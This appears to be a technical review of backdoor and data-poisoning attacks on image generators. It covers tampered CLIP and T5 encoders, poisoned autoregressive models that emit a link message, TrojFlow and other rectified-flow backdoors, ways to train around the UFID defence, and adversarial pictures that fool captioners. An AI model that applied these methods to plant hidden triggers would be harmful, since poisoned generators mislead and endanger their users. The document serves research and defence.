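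The two kinds of encoder carry different information. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes CLIP as good at broad concepts and style, and T5 as the source of syntax, spatial relations and spelling. Esser and colleagues note that the pooled vector, which comes only from the CLIP models, keeps only coarse information about the prompt. Style is coarse information, so it makes sense that the two CLIP models control it. CLIP-G has 695 million parameters and the other CLIP model has 123 million, which may be why CLIP-G could replace an object on its own.

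The choice of trigger probably made the object attack easier. When a prompt contains "dog" spelled with a Cyrillic "o", the clean encoders receive an unfamiliar string and may convey "dog" only weakly, leaving little for an altered CLIP-G to override. If the trigger were an ordinary word that the clean encoders understand, the attacker might need to alter more encoders. Testing Stable Diffusion 3 with both kinds of trigger would show whether the trigger matters.

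### Small adapters and older models

The three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 have 5.58 billion parameters, about 85% of them in T5-XXL, but their size gives little protection against tampering. Chen and colleagues used low-rank adapters, a method they call MELT, with 11.4 million parameters for all three encoders and 6.3 million for CLIP-G alone, between 0.11% and 0.2% of the total. The adapters worked as well as full retraining (see table) and left ordinary pictures almost unchanged, with FID between 24.29 and 25.01 against 24.46 for the clean model.

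FID may miss some of the damage. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that poisoning an encoder causes lasting changes in meaning even for prompts without the trigger, and that these changes spread from the target concept to related ones. Wu and colleagues' cat memes similarly spread to dogs.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested the adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with one target each for scene, object and style. Success rates were 97% to 100% on version 1.5 and 94% to 100% on SDXL. For object replacement, two rival attacks that change the U-Net instead of the text encoder were much less successful on SDXL than on version 1.5. A personalisation method fell from 92% to 6%, and EvilEdit, which rewrites cross-attention weights, fell from 100% to 46%. Encoder attacks appear to transfer between generators more easily than attacks on the U-Net.

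The exact figures are less reliable than they look, because Li and colleagues tested the same two rival methods and got very different results. When turning dogs into cats, EvilEdit scored 0% on version 1.5 and 13% on SDXL, while the personalisation method scored 100% and 50%. They used the plain word "dog" as the trigger, which may account for some of the difference. They also found that the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* scored 91% on version 1.5, 79% on SDXL and 0% on version 2.1. They don't explain the failure on version 2.1, but it means we can't assume that a method will work on a new encoder just because both encoders are versions of CLIP.

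### Changing only T5 in FLUX.1

Li and colleagues tested FLUX.1, which Chen and colleagues did not, using an attack that needs no training data and takes about 25 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack makes a small change to one weight matrix in a middle layer of the encoder. If x is the vector entering that layer, the change adds ⟨v, x⟩u to the layer's output. The vector v determines which inputs are affected, and u determines the direction in which their outputs shift. The attacker chooses v and u so that the trigger word's output is close to the target word's, while ⟨v, x⟩ stays close to zero for other words.

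In FLUX.1, editing T5 alone was enough to replace an object. With "dog" as the trigger and "cat" as the target, a classifier found a cat in 95% of the pictures, even though CLIP's pooled vector still described a dog. This fits the different roles of the two encoders in FLUX.1. In Stable Diffusion 3, altering CLIP-G alone produced the same kind of change, with T5 left clean. An attacker who moves from one model to the other therefore has to pick a different encoder.

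The edit did more harm to ordinary pictures in FLUX.1 than in the older models. FID rose from 29.48 to 32.75, compared with rises of 0.30 to 1.14 for the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Li and colleagues tested. They call this a moderate loss of quality that needs more work. The FLUX.1 result comes from a single pair of words and short prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The same pair scored 100% in one of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 93% in another, so the gap between 95% on FLUX.1 and 98% on SDXL does not show which model is more resistant.

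Work on removing bias supports the view that small encoder changes can steer FLUX. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) describes a method for correcting stereotypes by editing only the vectors that represent a word at the encoder's input, which total 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4,864 in FLUX.

Neither study tested whether changing only CLIP would alter the style of FLUX.1 pictures, or whether changing only T5 would replace a whole scene. Briglia and colleagues changed both encoders at once, so their nudity result does not show the effect of changing either one alone.

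Many users add a LoRA to the image network after downloading a model, which can disrupt an encoder backdoor. Li and colleagues tried ten LoRAs from Civitai. With five unrelated to the trigger or target, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time on average. With five that taught the model about particular dogs, the average was 64%, and one of them stopped the attack completely. Because the protection depends on which LoRA a user chooses, comparing the encoder file with the original release would be more dependable. Stable Diffusion 3 uses frozen copies of published models, so any edit would show up. However, compressed versions of T5, which many people use because the full model is so large, would also fail this check.

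### What this means for explicit images

Chen and colleagues tested no explicit targets; the most violent of their 17 targets was a soldier fighting in a war. Their results for four kinds of change still indicate how much of Stable Diffusion 3 an attacker would have to alter to produce explicit images. Turning a harmless prompt into an unrelated explicit scene replaces the whole scene, which required altering all three text encoders in their tests. Making a person already in the prompt appear undressed is closer to changing the style or one object, which required altering only the CLIP models. This easier attack is also more worrying for users who ask for pictures of people.

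Li and colleagues tried an attack of this easier kind, linking an everyday adjective to nudity so that prompts containing the adjective produced nude figures. They show example pictures but give no success rate, and they don't report trying the attack on FLUX.1.

An encoder attack can only redirect the image network to something it can already generate. Struppek and colleagues pointed out that such backdoors fail if the target concept was carefully filtered out of the generator's training data. That protection is doubtful for nudity, since Briglia and colleagues could steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 into generating it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has the same three text encoders as Stable Diffusion 3, according to *oboro* (2025), but the result may not hold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

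The same limit matters more for hateful memes. An encoder attack needs a prompt that makes the clean model draw the target, and no such prompt exists for a caricature the generator never learned. Wu and colleagues could teach Stable Diffusion v2 a meme because they trained its image network on pictures of it. An attacker who can change only the encoder would be limited to hateful content that words can describe.

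### One vision-language model as the encoder

Some newer generators have gone back to a single encoder. Alibaba's Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 uses a Mistral vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. Others have added encoders, such as HiDream-I1, which has four.

Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 each use a single text encoder, so an attacker who tampers with it leaves no clean encoder to counteract the change. Replacing a whole scene should therefore be easier than in Stable Diffusion 3, where the attacker had to alter all three encoders. The size of the new encoders is probably a weak defence, since adapters with 0.2% of the parameters were enough to tamper with T5-XXL. Both points are extrapolations, because researchers do not appear to have published an encoder attack on either model, and a vision-language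 model may spread the meaning of a prompt across its layers differently from CLIP or T5.

A vision-language encoder can also take in a picture, such as one a user wants edited, so an attacker could put a trigger in the picture too. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tested both kinds of trigger by poisoning the training data of InstructPix2Pix, an older editing model. The text trigger accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect. In one typical set-up, it contributed 0.95 on their scale and the image trigger contributed 0.005, and using both added no benefit. However, InstructPix2Pix processes the picture and the instruction in separate networks, so the balance could differ where one model processes both.

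Video generators with frozen text encoders are open to the same kind of tampering, whatever they learned from their clips.

### Generators with no separate encoder

Unified autoregressive models have no separate text encoder. One transformer reads the prompt and generates the picture token by token, much as a language model generates text. An attacker therefore can't swap in a tampered encoder, but poisoned training pairs can change how the model interprets a word as well as how it draws. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text encoders are frozen during training, so poisoned pairs don't change them.

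Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, attacked several of these models both by poisoning data and by training the weights directly. For the data attack, they fine-tuned a LoRA on 10,000 image-text pairs, 100 of them poisoned. Each poisoned picture contained a logo or symbol, and its prompt contained a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "freedom" or a Greek letter that looks like "o". When prompts contained the trigger, the symbol appeared in 34% to 70% of pictures from the Liquid model and 40% to 86% from Janus-Pro. Without the trigger, it appeared in at most 2%. Emu3 was much harder to poison, and the two symbols tried appeared in 13% and 17% of its triggered pictures.

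The attack could also carry over into text. The researchers added examples that paired the poisoned pictures with a message containing a link, so that the model first drew the symbol and then, with that picture in its context, wrote the message. They tested different shares of poison and lengths of training on Liquid. Each training step used one example, so multiplying the two gives the approximate number of steps spent on poison:

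| Poisoned share | Training steps | Steps on poisoned examples | Symbol and message both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 37.2% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 44.5% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 57.2% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 61.9% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 49.2% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 72.3% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86.4% |

Success rises with the number of training steps spent on poisoned examples, and the share of poisoned examples matters much less once that number is fixed. Longer training can largely make up for a hundredfold difference in share, from 0.1% to 10%. At shares of 5% or more, the target also began to appear without the trigger in 2% to 7% of cases, which is a drawback for the attacker. These are fine-tuning runs with one trigger and one symbol, so they don't show whether the pattern would hold in pretraining.

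Developers can weaken the link between picture and message by training on each pair in both directions, from text to image and from image to text. This cut joint success from 57.2% to 2.4% in the "freedom" test. Braun and colleagues caution that it does not remove a backdoor that affects only the picture.

Their direct attack on the weights resembles the one in *Rickrolling the Artist*. A student copy learns to respond to the trigger as a frozen teacher responds to the attacker's prompt, but it matches the teacher's predictions for each image token instead of its text vectors. Both attacks are limited to targets the teacher can draw. The clean models could not properly draw the anarchy symbol or an invented pear logo, so the researchers used poisoned pictures for those. They also show triggered examples of nudity and gore from Liquid and Emu3, again without success rates.

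Braun and colleagues did not test this attack on systems that pair a language model with a diffusion generator. They cite related work in which poisoned data made such a system generate pictures with details from the user's earlier messages hidden in them.

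## Backdoors in rectified flow models

Poisoned pictures, unlike a tampered text encoder, have to change the image network to work. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, that network was trained with rectified flow instead of noise prediction. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (August 2026), it is still unclear whether conclusions about backdoors in diffusion models hold for flow-based generators.

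In theory, a network that fits its training data perfectly would generate poisoned images equally often whether it was trained with a diffusion or a flow-matching objective. Real networks don't fit perfectly, so experiments still matter, and there are only a few on flow models.

### The two training losses

Both objectives start from a training picture x (in practice its latent) and its caption c. The training program draws random noise ε, picks a noise level t between 0 (clean picture) and 1 (pure noise), and mixes x and ε into x_t. The network receives x_t, t and c.

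A noise-prediction model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 minimises

L_noise = average of ‖ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε‖², with x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where ε̂ is the network's output, and α_t and σ_t set the amounts of picture and noise. Rectified flow minimises

L_flow = average of ‖v̂(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x)‖², with x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

The target ε − x, called the velocity, is the direction of the straight line from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler follows the predicted velocity backwards.

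Many pairs of picture and noise could have produced the same mixture. A squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average of all the targets that fit the input, so the best noise predictor outputs the average noise, ε*, and the best flow network outputs the average velocity, v*. On the straight path x = (x_t − tε)/(1 − t), and therefore

ε − x = (ε − x_t)/(1 − t)

The network already has x_t and t, so averaging both sides gives

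v* = (ε* − x_t)/(1 − t)

A perfect noise predictor can therefore be converted into a perfect velocity predictor, and vice versa. Older diffusion models mix picture and noise in other proportions, but dividing their x_t by α_t + σ_t puts it on the straight path at noise level σ_t/(α_t + σ_t). Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025) used this kind of conversion in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* to show that DDIM, a common diffusion sampler that adds no fresh noise, takes the same steps as the standard flow sampler. The equivalence requires the starting noise to be Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve).

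The two losses weight the noise levels differently. The squared error in velocity is the squared error in noise divided by (1 − t)², so it is 4 times as large at t = 0.5 and 100 times as large at t = 0.9. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, proves that any positive weighting over time has the same minimiser, so this difference doesn't change the optimum.

### How often an exact model draws the poison

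Suppose that n clean and m poisoned training pictures share one caption, and that a model has reached the exact minimum of either loss. Starting from noise, it follows v* towards t = 0. At every level along the way, its half-finished pictures have the same distribution as the training pictures with that much noise added. At t = 0 there is no noise left, so the outputs are the training pictures themselves, each with probability 1/(n + m). Therefore

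P(poisoned picture) = m/(n + m)

With 900 clean and 100 poisoned pictures, the model draws a poisoned one 10% of the time.

In a simplified example, each picture is a single number, −1 for the 900 clean pictures and +1 for the 100 poisoned ones. The rectified flow model draws a starting number from a standard bell curve and moves it smoothly to −1 or +1. Paths cannot cross, so the top tenth of starting numbers, those above about 1.28, end at +1. An exact noise-prediction model sampled with DDIM splits the starting numbers at the same point. A real latent has thousands of numbers and a far more complicated boundary, but the region of starting noise that leads to poisoned pictures still has a probability of 10%.

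The formula doesn't depend on the objective or the backbone, so a U-Net and a transformer of any size would generate the poisoned pictures equally often if both reached the minimum training loss. The text encoder only has to give different captions different vectors. If the poisoned captions contain a trigger that no clean caption contains, n is zero and the formula gives a rate of 100%, however few poisoned pictures there are. For an ordinary word, n is the number of clean pictures whose captions contain it, which is why concept sparsity helped Nightshade.

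An exact model would be useless as a generator, though, because it could only return its training pictures. *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (2026) makes this point about flow matching and notes that the exact solution for diffusion models memorises in the same way. Trained networks generate new pictures because they don't reach the minimum of the training loss, but researchers have not settled why their errors lead to useful new pictures. One proposed explanation was the randomness of the training targets. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) argues against it, and networks trained directly on the exact average velocity generalise just as well.

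### Real rates against the formula

The formula is thus a baseline. The poisoning experiments on image generators land on both sides of it:

| Experiment | Clean pictures competing (n) | Poisoned pictures (m) | m/(n + m) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, small model from scratch | 2,260 | 500 | 18% | 82% |
| Shan and colleagues, finished models trained further | about 160 | 750 | 82% | 85% |
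| Kakebayashi and Mori, Stable Diffusion v2 | about 160 | 100 | 38% | 0.8% |
| Jang and colleagues, logos in FLUX.1 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% | 23.88% |

The first three rows cover mislabelled pairs without hidden changes. The figure of 160 is an estimate based on how often the average concept appears in web data, and the studies defined success differently, so only the large differences mean much.

Short fine-tuning explains some of these results. Fine-tuning moves a pretrained model towards the minimum for the smaller update set, and stopping early leaves it somewhere between its starting point and that minimum. Shan and colleagues trained their pretrained models long enough to get close to the 82% that the formula gives for the update set alone. The logos in FLUX.1 fell far short of 100%, perhaps because the model never fully learned a small detail that no caption mentioned.

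Similar captions also affect one another. The exact solution treats each caption separately and doesn't cover captions missing from the training set. That is why Wu and colleagues' cat memes could spread to dogs until one correct dog picture gave that caption its own solution. In a larger dataset, clean pictures with related captions also compete with the poison. The first row of the table counts all related pictures as competitors, including many whose captions never mention the attacked word, so its 18% is probably too low.

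The weighting of noise levels also starts to matter once a network falls short of the minimum, because the network fits the heavily weighted levels best. Gao and colleagues describe the weighting as a balance between coarse structure and fine detail. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) reviews one recipe that emphasises intermediate levels, on the hypothesis that recognisable content forms there. Stable Diffusion 3 also trains more often on intermediate levels. A poison that changes the subject of a picture might therefore take hold sooner in such a model, and one that adds a faint pattern might take longer. Neither effect has been measured, and the weighting would not neatly separate flow models from diffusion models anyway. Gao and colleagues found that the plain flow weighting is identical to a common diffusion setting, and that Stable Diffusion 3's version is very close to that of EDM, an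 earlier diffusion recipe.

### Why guidance can amplify poison

Most generators exaggerate the effect of the prompt with a technique called guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the sampler moves past the first, away from the second:

v_guided = v(no caption) + w · [v(caption) − v(no caption)]

When w = 1, the guided prediction is the same as the ordinary prediction, and larger values make the output follow the prompt more strictly. Noise-prediction models use the same rule. The conversion between noise and velocity also holds for guided predictions, so guidance should affect the poison in an exact flow model just as it would in an exact diffusion model.

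Guidance approximately reweights each picture x in proportion to p(c | x)^(w − 1), where p(c | x) is the chance that a picture like x comes with the caption c. Pictures that occur with only one caption therefore become more likely relative to pictures that occur with several.

Take the 900 clean and 100 poisoned pictures again, all captioned "a photo of a dog", and add 900 more dog pictures of the same kind captioned "a photo of a pet". Given a clean dog picture, the chance of the "dog" caption is now one half, while for a poisoned picture it is 1. Each increase of w by one then halves the weight of the clean pictures relative to the poison:

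| Guidance weight w | Clean : poisoned | Poisoned share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 : 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 450 : 100 | 18% |
| 3 | 225 : 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 56 : 100 | 64% |

Guided sampling follows this distribution only roughly, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The table also suggests that guidance would have little effect on Jang and colleagues' logos, which were not tied to any caption.

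### Generated pictures more poisoned than the training set

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, measured how far a real model departs from m/(n + m), which they calculate for their own training sets. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, which has ten categories of photos, and on Caltech15, which has fifteen with 200 pictures each. They stamped a small black-and-white square on a share of the pictures from all categories but one, and gave those pictures the caption of the remaining category, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". The attacker changes only the data and doesn't control the training or sampling. The researchers call the square a trigger, but it is a mark that appears in the output, not something a user supplies.

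When 10% of Caltech15's other pictures are poisoned, the target caption is attached to 280 mislabelled pictures and 200 correct ones, so 58.3% of its training pictures are mislabelled. Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from that caption, and 94.0% of them carried the mark. In their NeurIPS slides, *Data Poison Diffusion Models*, they summarise this as "Generation Is More Poisoned Than Training".

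| Training set and poisoned share | m/(n + m) | Wrong subject, with mark | Right subject, with mark | All with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | about 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | about 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41.2% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58.3% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

The ImageNette baselines assume categories of equal size.

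The formula predicts fairly well how often the model draws the wrong subject, which exceeds the baseline by 3 to 12 percentage points. Most of the excess comes from images of garbage trucks and binoculars that are correct except for the mark. No training picture combined the right subject with the mark, so an exact model could never draw that combination. The network must have learned the mark as a separate feature of the caption and recombined it with clean content.

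That kind of recombination may depend on the backbone. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* discusses a theory that convolutional networks build new images from small patches of many training images. A U-Net that works this way could easily paste a square into a clean scene. Transformers relate distant parts of an image more directly and might recombine patches less, or differently. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned only the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results don't show whether the backbone matters.

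Pan and colleagues also varied the guidance weight. Stronger guidance produced more marked pictures, especially with 10% poison, as the argument about captions predicts, but changing the amount of poison had a larger effect. On a small model trained from scratch, a different sampler reduced the share of marked pictures with the wrong subject by 17.1%. They attribute this to the sampler's extra randomness, but the one they compared it with also adds random noise.

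The amplification also helps a defender, who can look for poison in a model's output instead of its training set. When 5% of ImageNette pictures carried a faint Hello Kitty pattern, one detector scored 0.561 on the training pictures and 0.766 on generated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### TrojFlow

In December 2024, Qi and Xu published the first experiments on backdoors in rectified flow models. Their attack, TrojFlow, puts the trigger in the starting noise. A normal model maps a region of the noise to each kind of picture, and TrojFlow adds a special kind of noise that the model always turns into the attacker's target.

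They trained a rectified flow model from scratch for a million steps on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten categories. Then they fine-tuned it on two tasks at once. The first was ordinary training, with straight paths between random noise and any photo, and the second used straight paths between triggered noise and photos of horses. In one version, the triggered noise was a blend of 60% random noise and 40% of a Hello Kitty picture, and in another it was random noise with a white patch in one corner.

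After 40,000 steps, a classifier recognised a horse in 94.10% of the pictures generated from blended noise and 91.60% of those from patched noise. The FID for ordinary noise rose from 4.19 to 4.66 with the blended trigger and 4.54 with the patched one, a small loss of quality. The high success rates are unsurprising because ordinary and triggered starting noise differ across 3,072 numbers, so a network can easily separate them. Training on clean pictures therefore doesn't weaken the backdoor, just as it doesn't weaken one tied to a rare trigger word.

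Rectified flow made the attack simpler to design. For *TrojDiff*, an earlier attack on diffusion models, Chen, Song and Li (2023) had to derive a new noising process that ends in triggered noise, and a matching way to reverse it. Rectified flow can connect any two distributions with straight lines, so Qi and Xu only had to swap the starting noise. This is why they call flow models natural targets. The simpler design saves the attacker some mathematics but doesn't show that the finished model is more vulnerable.

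For that they relied on the comparison with TrojDiff's published success rates:

| Fine-tuning steps | TrojFlow | TrojDiff | Sampler behind the TrojDiff figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 75.57% | 0% | DDIM |
| 30,000 | 93.85% | not reported | |
| 40,000 | 94.10% | not reported | |
| 50,000 | 93.60% | 85.9% | DDIM |
| 100,000 | 92.71% | 90.10% | DDPM |

The TrojDiff column mixes results from two samplers. DDPM took 1,000 steps and added fresh noise at each one, while DDIM took 100 steps and added none. With DDIM, TrojDiff reached 87.30% after 100,000 training steps.

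The two studies also used different classifiers to count horses. Qi and Xu's recognised 99.10% of real horse photos, and TrojDiff's recognised only 90.00%. At 50,000 steps, dividing each study's result by its classifier's rate on real photos gives about 94% for TrojFlow (from 93.60%) and about 95% for TrojDiff (from 85.9%). This removes the gap of almost eight points, though the correction is crude because generated horses may be easier to recognise than real ones.

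The difference at 20,000 steps is too large for the classifier to explain. Still, in another test, Qi and Xu tied one fixed noise pattern to one picture of Mickey Mouse and found that the model learned the backdoor suddenly. The error was 0.2007 after 10,000 steps and 0.0223 after 15,000. If TrojDiff's backdoor also appears abruptly, 20,000 steps may have fallen just before the jump in one model and just after it in the other. The learning rate or the base model could change the timing of the jump as easily as the objective could. The comparison is decent evidence that flow models are no harder to attack in this way, but weak evidence that they are easier.

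The experiments also differ greatly from Stable Diffusion 3. The pictures are tiny, and for the 64-pixel faces in the CelebA dataset Qi and Xu show only examples because they lacked the computing power to do more. The model takes no text, so the experiments don't test whether poisoning can create false links between words and pictures. Controlling the training would also not be enough for an attacker, because someone who downloads FLUX.1 normally lets the software draw the starting noise at random. The attacker would have to supply the sampling code as well, or persuade the user to load a prepared noise file.

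### Two defences for diffusion models

Qi and Xu tested two defences that other researchers had built for diffusion models, UFID and TERD.

The UFID defence changes the starting noise slightly, generates several pictures, and checks how similar they are. Clean noise should give quite different pictures after a small change, while triggered noise keeps giving the target. With the backdoor that links one noise pattern to one picture, noise close to the trigger still produced Mickey Mouse or badly damaged images, which UFID could notice. Qi and Xu then added a third training task that mapped noise close to the trigger to ordinary pictures, and only the exact trigger still worked. An attacker who knows how UFID works can therefore train around it. The evidence is a set of sample pictures with no detection rate, and the test did not include the 94.10% attack on horses.

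TERD tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It feeds in pairs of very noisy inputs with a guessed trigger and adjusts the guess until the model treats both consistently. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target picture, so random noise is substituted for it. This works for noise-prediction models because the picture has almost vanished from the input at the noisy end and does not appear in the training target. In rectified flow the target is ε − x, so the unknown picture is always part of it. Qi and Xu adapted TERD to velocity prediction, but it failed to recover the Hello Kitty trigger that it had found in a TrojDiff model.

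The failure may come from the adaptation rather than from rectified flow. Rearranging the velocity equation gives x_t + (1 − t)v̂ as the model's estimate of the starting noise, a target that does not include the unknown picture. A defender could convert the flow model's output this way and run TERD much as designed. Qi and Xu's pseudocode also adds the stand-in picture at full strength at the noisy end, where the model's own training path has almost removed the picture. Nobody seems to have tried the conversion, so it is too early to conclude that flow models resist this kind of inspection.

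### Transformer backbones

TrojFlow changes the objective, while *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a diffusion objective and tests several transformers. It attacks a very different kind of model, one that learns to restore noisy pictures so that other software can reuse its internal representation of them, for example to classify photos. The trigger is a small patch in the corner of an input picture. The backdoor makes the model's representation of that picture match the one for a chosen image, such as a cartoon girl, and the model then outputs the cartoon girl instead of restoring the input. The attacker runs the training with a special loss, and the model takes no prompts.

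With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack on one diffusion transformer, DiT-L/2, succeeded between 86.75% and 94.67% of the time, depending on the dataset. To compare backbones, the researchers trained three more (DiT-XL/2, U-ViT and Swin-UNet) and measured the pixel error between output and target. The error fell with longer training on all four. DiT-XL/2 had the lowest final error, 0.1127, followed closely by U-ViT at 0.1179. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary U-Net, so it shows that the attack works across transformers but not whether they are easier or harder to attack than U-Nets.

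The success rates also seem to overstate how well the model reproduced the target in some images. On CIFAR-10, the target appeared only partially at a 5% poisoning rate, and the model needed 10% to 20% to reproduce it fully.

The older baseline attacks, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, were designed for U-Net diffusion models but succeeded 71.02% and 73.18% of the time on the same DiT-L/2 transformer. The TERD defence also worked there against BadDiffusion, catching 85.12% of the triggered inputs and cutting the success rate to 8.12%. The transformer backbone therefore did not stop the older attacks or disable the defence. Against BadRSSD, TERD caught only 6.74% of triggered inputs, which the researchers attribute to hiding the trigger in the representation instead of the pixels.

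BadRSSD's success also varied with the sampler, from 72.18% with DDIM to 92.37% with DDPM. An exact model would generate the target equally often with any accurate sampler, so this gap is another sign that trained networks are far from the minimum. The gap matters for newer generators because they usually use deterministic samplers with few steps, as does Open-Sora, a video model that samples along a flow.

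### A word as the trigger in Stable Diffusion 3.5

*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a rectified flow model that uses a transformer and takes text prompts. The triggers are rare words. A prompt for sunglasses, for example, would produce a sandwich if it also contained the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model on poisoned and clean pairs. The paper mainly studies what happens when several attackers do this to the same model one after another, so its standard test has eight attackers.

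They ran the attack on three generations of Stable Diffusion:

| Model | Success, human judges | Success, CLIP score | Clean prompts still correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| SDXL | 96.6% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.7% | 89.8% | 96.1% |

The attack succeeds slightly less often with each newer model on both measures. The human evaluation used 100 pictures per model, with one judge per picture, so a two-point gap could be chance. Even the full drop from version 1.5 to 3.5 is small in practice. The attack still works 19 times out of 20, so it has carried over.

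The method first trains the text encoder to move the meaning of the trigger phrase towards the target, then trains the image network. Chen and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 showed that altered encoders alone can be enough to replace an object. The Hydra result therefore shows that someone who controls the fine-tuning can backdoor a rectified flow model through its prompts, but not how much the flow network contributed.

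*FlowHijack* (2026) describes an attack that puts a backdoor in the flow itself, in a robot controller that uses flow matching to produce movements. An earlier attack tried to change how the controller's vision-language part represents the camera image, which conflicted with what that part had learned. FlowHijack changes the flow's velocities instead. It succeeded up to 100% of the time, while performance on normal tasks typically fell by less than 3.5%. Its target is a movement, which has far fewer numbers than a picture, so the result is weak evidence of how many poisoned examples an image generator would need.

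## Filtered data and machine-written captions

Most experiments so far add poisoned images directly to the training data. An image planted on the web first has to get through the developer's data preparation, which has changed a great deal since Stable Diffusion 1.5. Developers of newer generators replace many web captions with machine-written ones and filter out some kinds of image. Either step can stop a poisoning attack, but machine captioning also gives attackers a new target.

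### How developers rewrite captions

OpenAI introduced large-scale recaptioning with DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Web captions are usually the text a website attaches to a picture, and they often leave out most of what the picture shows or describe something else. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) gives the example of a photo of a bathtub captioned with the address of a plumbing shop.

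"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" describes a captioner, a language model that also receives a CLIP embedding of the picture. After its first training, the captioner still left out details, so it was trained further on a small set of long descriptions covering the background, colours, style and any written text. It then captioned every picture in the dataset. For a picture of a bathtub, the new caption also mentioned the lamps, the window and a potted plant.

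During training, the program randomly picks either the original or the machine-written caption for each picture, with a fixed probability. Betker and colleagues kept some originals because a generator picks up the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a", and then handles human prompts badly. They planned to compare mixes with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% machine-written captions, but dropped the 65% mix midway because it was far behind. Higher shares gave pictures that matched their prompts better, so DALL-E 3 used 95%. Stable Diffusion 3 used 50%.

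Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), from the University of Chicago group behind Nightshade, checked the documentation of 13 generators for *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They found no information about captions for SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. Of the other ten, only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 relied on web captions alone. Every documented model from DALL-E 3 onwards used a vision-language model to write captions, and all of them except OpenAI's and Google's used one that anyone can download.

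### What happens to one mislabelled picture

Suppose an attacker posts a photo of a statue with the caption "a photo of a cat". The captioner works from the picture and writes something like "a stone statue in a park". The caption now matches the picture, so the generator learns about statues from it. If the developer used only machine-written captions and the captioner made no mistakes, ordinary dirty-label poison would stop working.

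Developers keep some original captions, though, so the false one still turns up part of the time. The size of the effect follows from the formula for an exact model, which draws poisoned pictures as often as they occur in training with the same caption. Take 900 real cat pictures and 100 mislabelled ones, and assume that the machine-written captions are all correct and mention the cat:

| Machine-written captions | Poisoned share of training on "cat" | Mislabelled pictures needed for a 10% share |
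|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 |
| 50%, as in Stable Diffusion 3 | 5.3% | 200 |
| 95%, as in DALL-E 3 | 0.6% | 2,000 |

Stable Diffusion 3's caption mix therefore only doubles the attacker's work, while DALL-E 3's multiplies it by twenty. Trained networks deviate greatly from this formula, so the ratios are a better guide than the percentages. The remaining false captions also have to get past any filter that compares pictures with their captions, like the one Shan and colleagues tested.

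Recaptioning replaces the attacker's caption but leaves the image in the training data. If an attacker posts a hateful meme captioned as a cat, the captioner may describe it as a cartoon of a man with a large nose, and the generator then learns to draw the meme for prompts like that instead of for "cat". Only a filter that recognises the meme would keep it out of the training data.

Poison in the picture itself, like Nightshade's, also survives, because its captions already match what the picture appears to show. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues add that such pictures are likely to have little effect on models other than the one the attacker designed them for, although in Nightshade's own tests the poison transferred well between U-Net models.

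The hidden logos of the Silent Branding attack are a less certain case. The model learns to add them by default because no caption mentions them. A captioner that writes long descriptions might mention "a backpack with a round red logo", which would tie the logo to those words and weaken the attack. A short caption would probably leave it out. This is an inference from how the attack works, and it could easily be tested by recaptioning a poisoned dataset in both styles.

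### Pictures that mislead the captioner

A captioner turns a picture into a list of numbers, called image features, and writes a caption from them. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a real photo, for example of a statue, until its features were close to those of a cat photo. A person still sees a statue, but the captioner describes a cat, so the developer's own software produces a dirty-label poison.

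If the developer writes new captions from the pictures, an attacker who controls a picture can also control its caption. This would help the kind of attacker that Carlini and colleagues studied, who controls some pictures but no captions.

The researchers attacked three open captioners that developers have used to label training data, including CogVLM, which was used to write captions for Stable Diffusion 3. They took pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and Photo Concept Bucket, a collection of high-quality photos, and chose 25 pairs of concepts in each. An attack succeeded if the caption named the false subject, left out the real one, and matched a picture of the false subject better.

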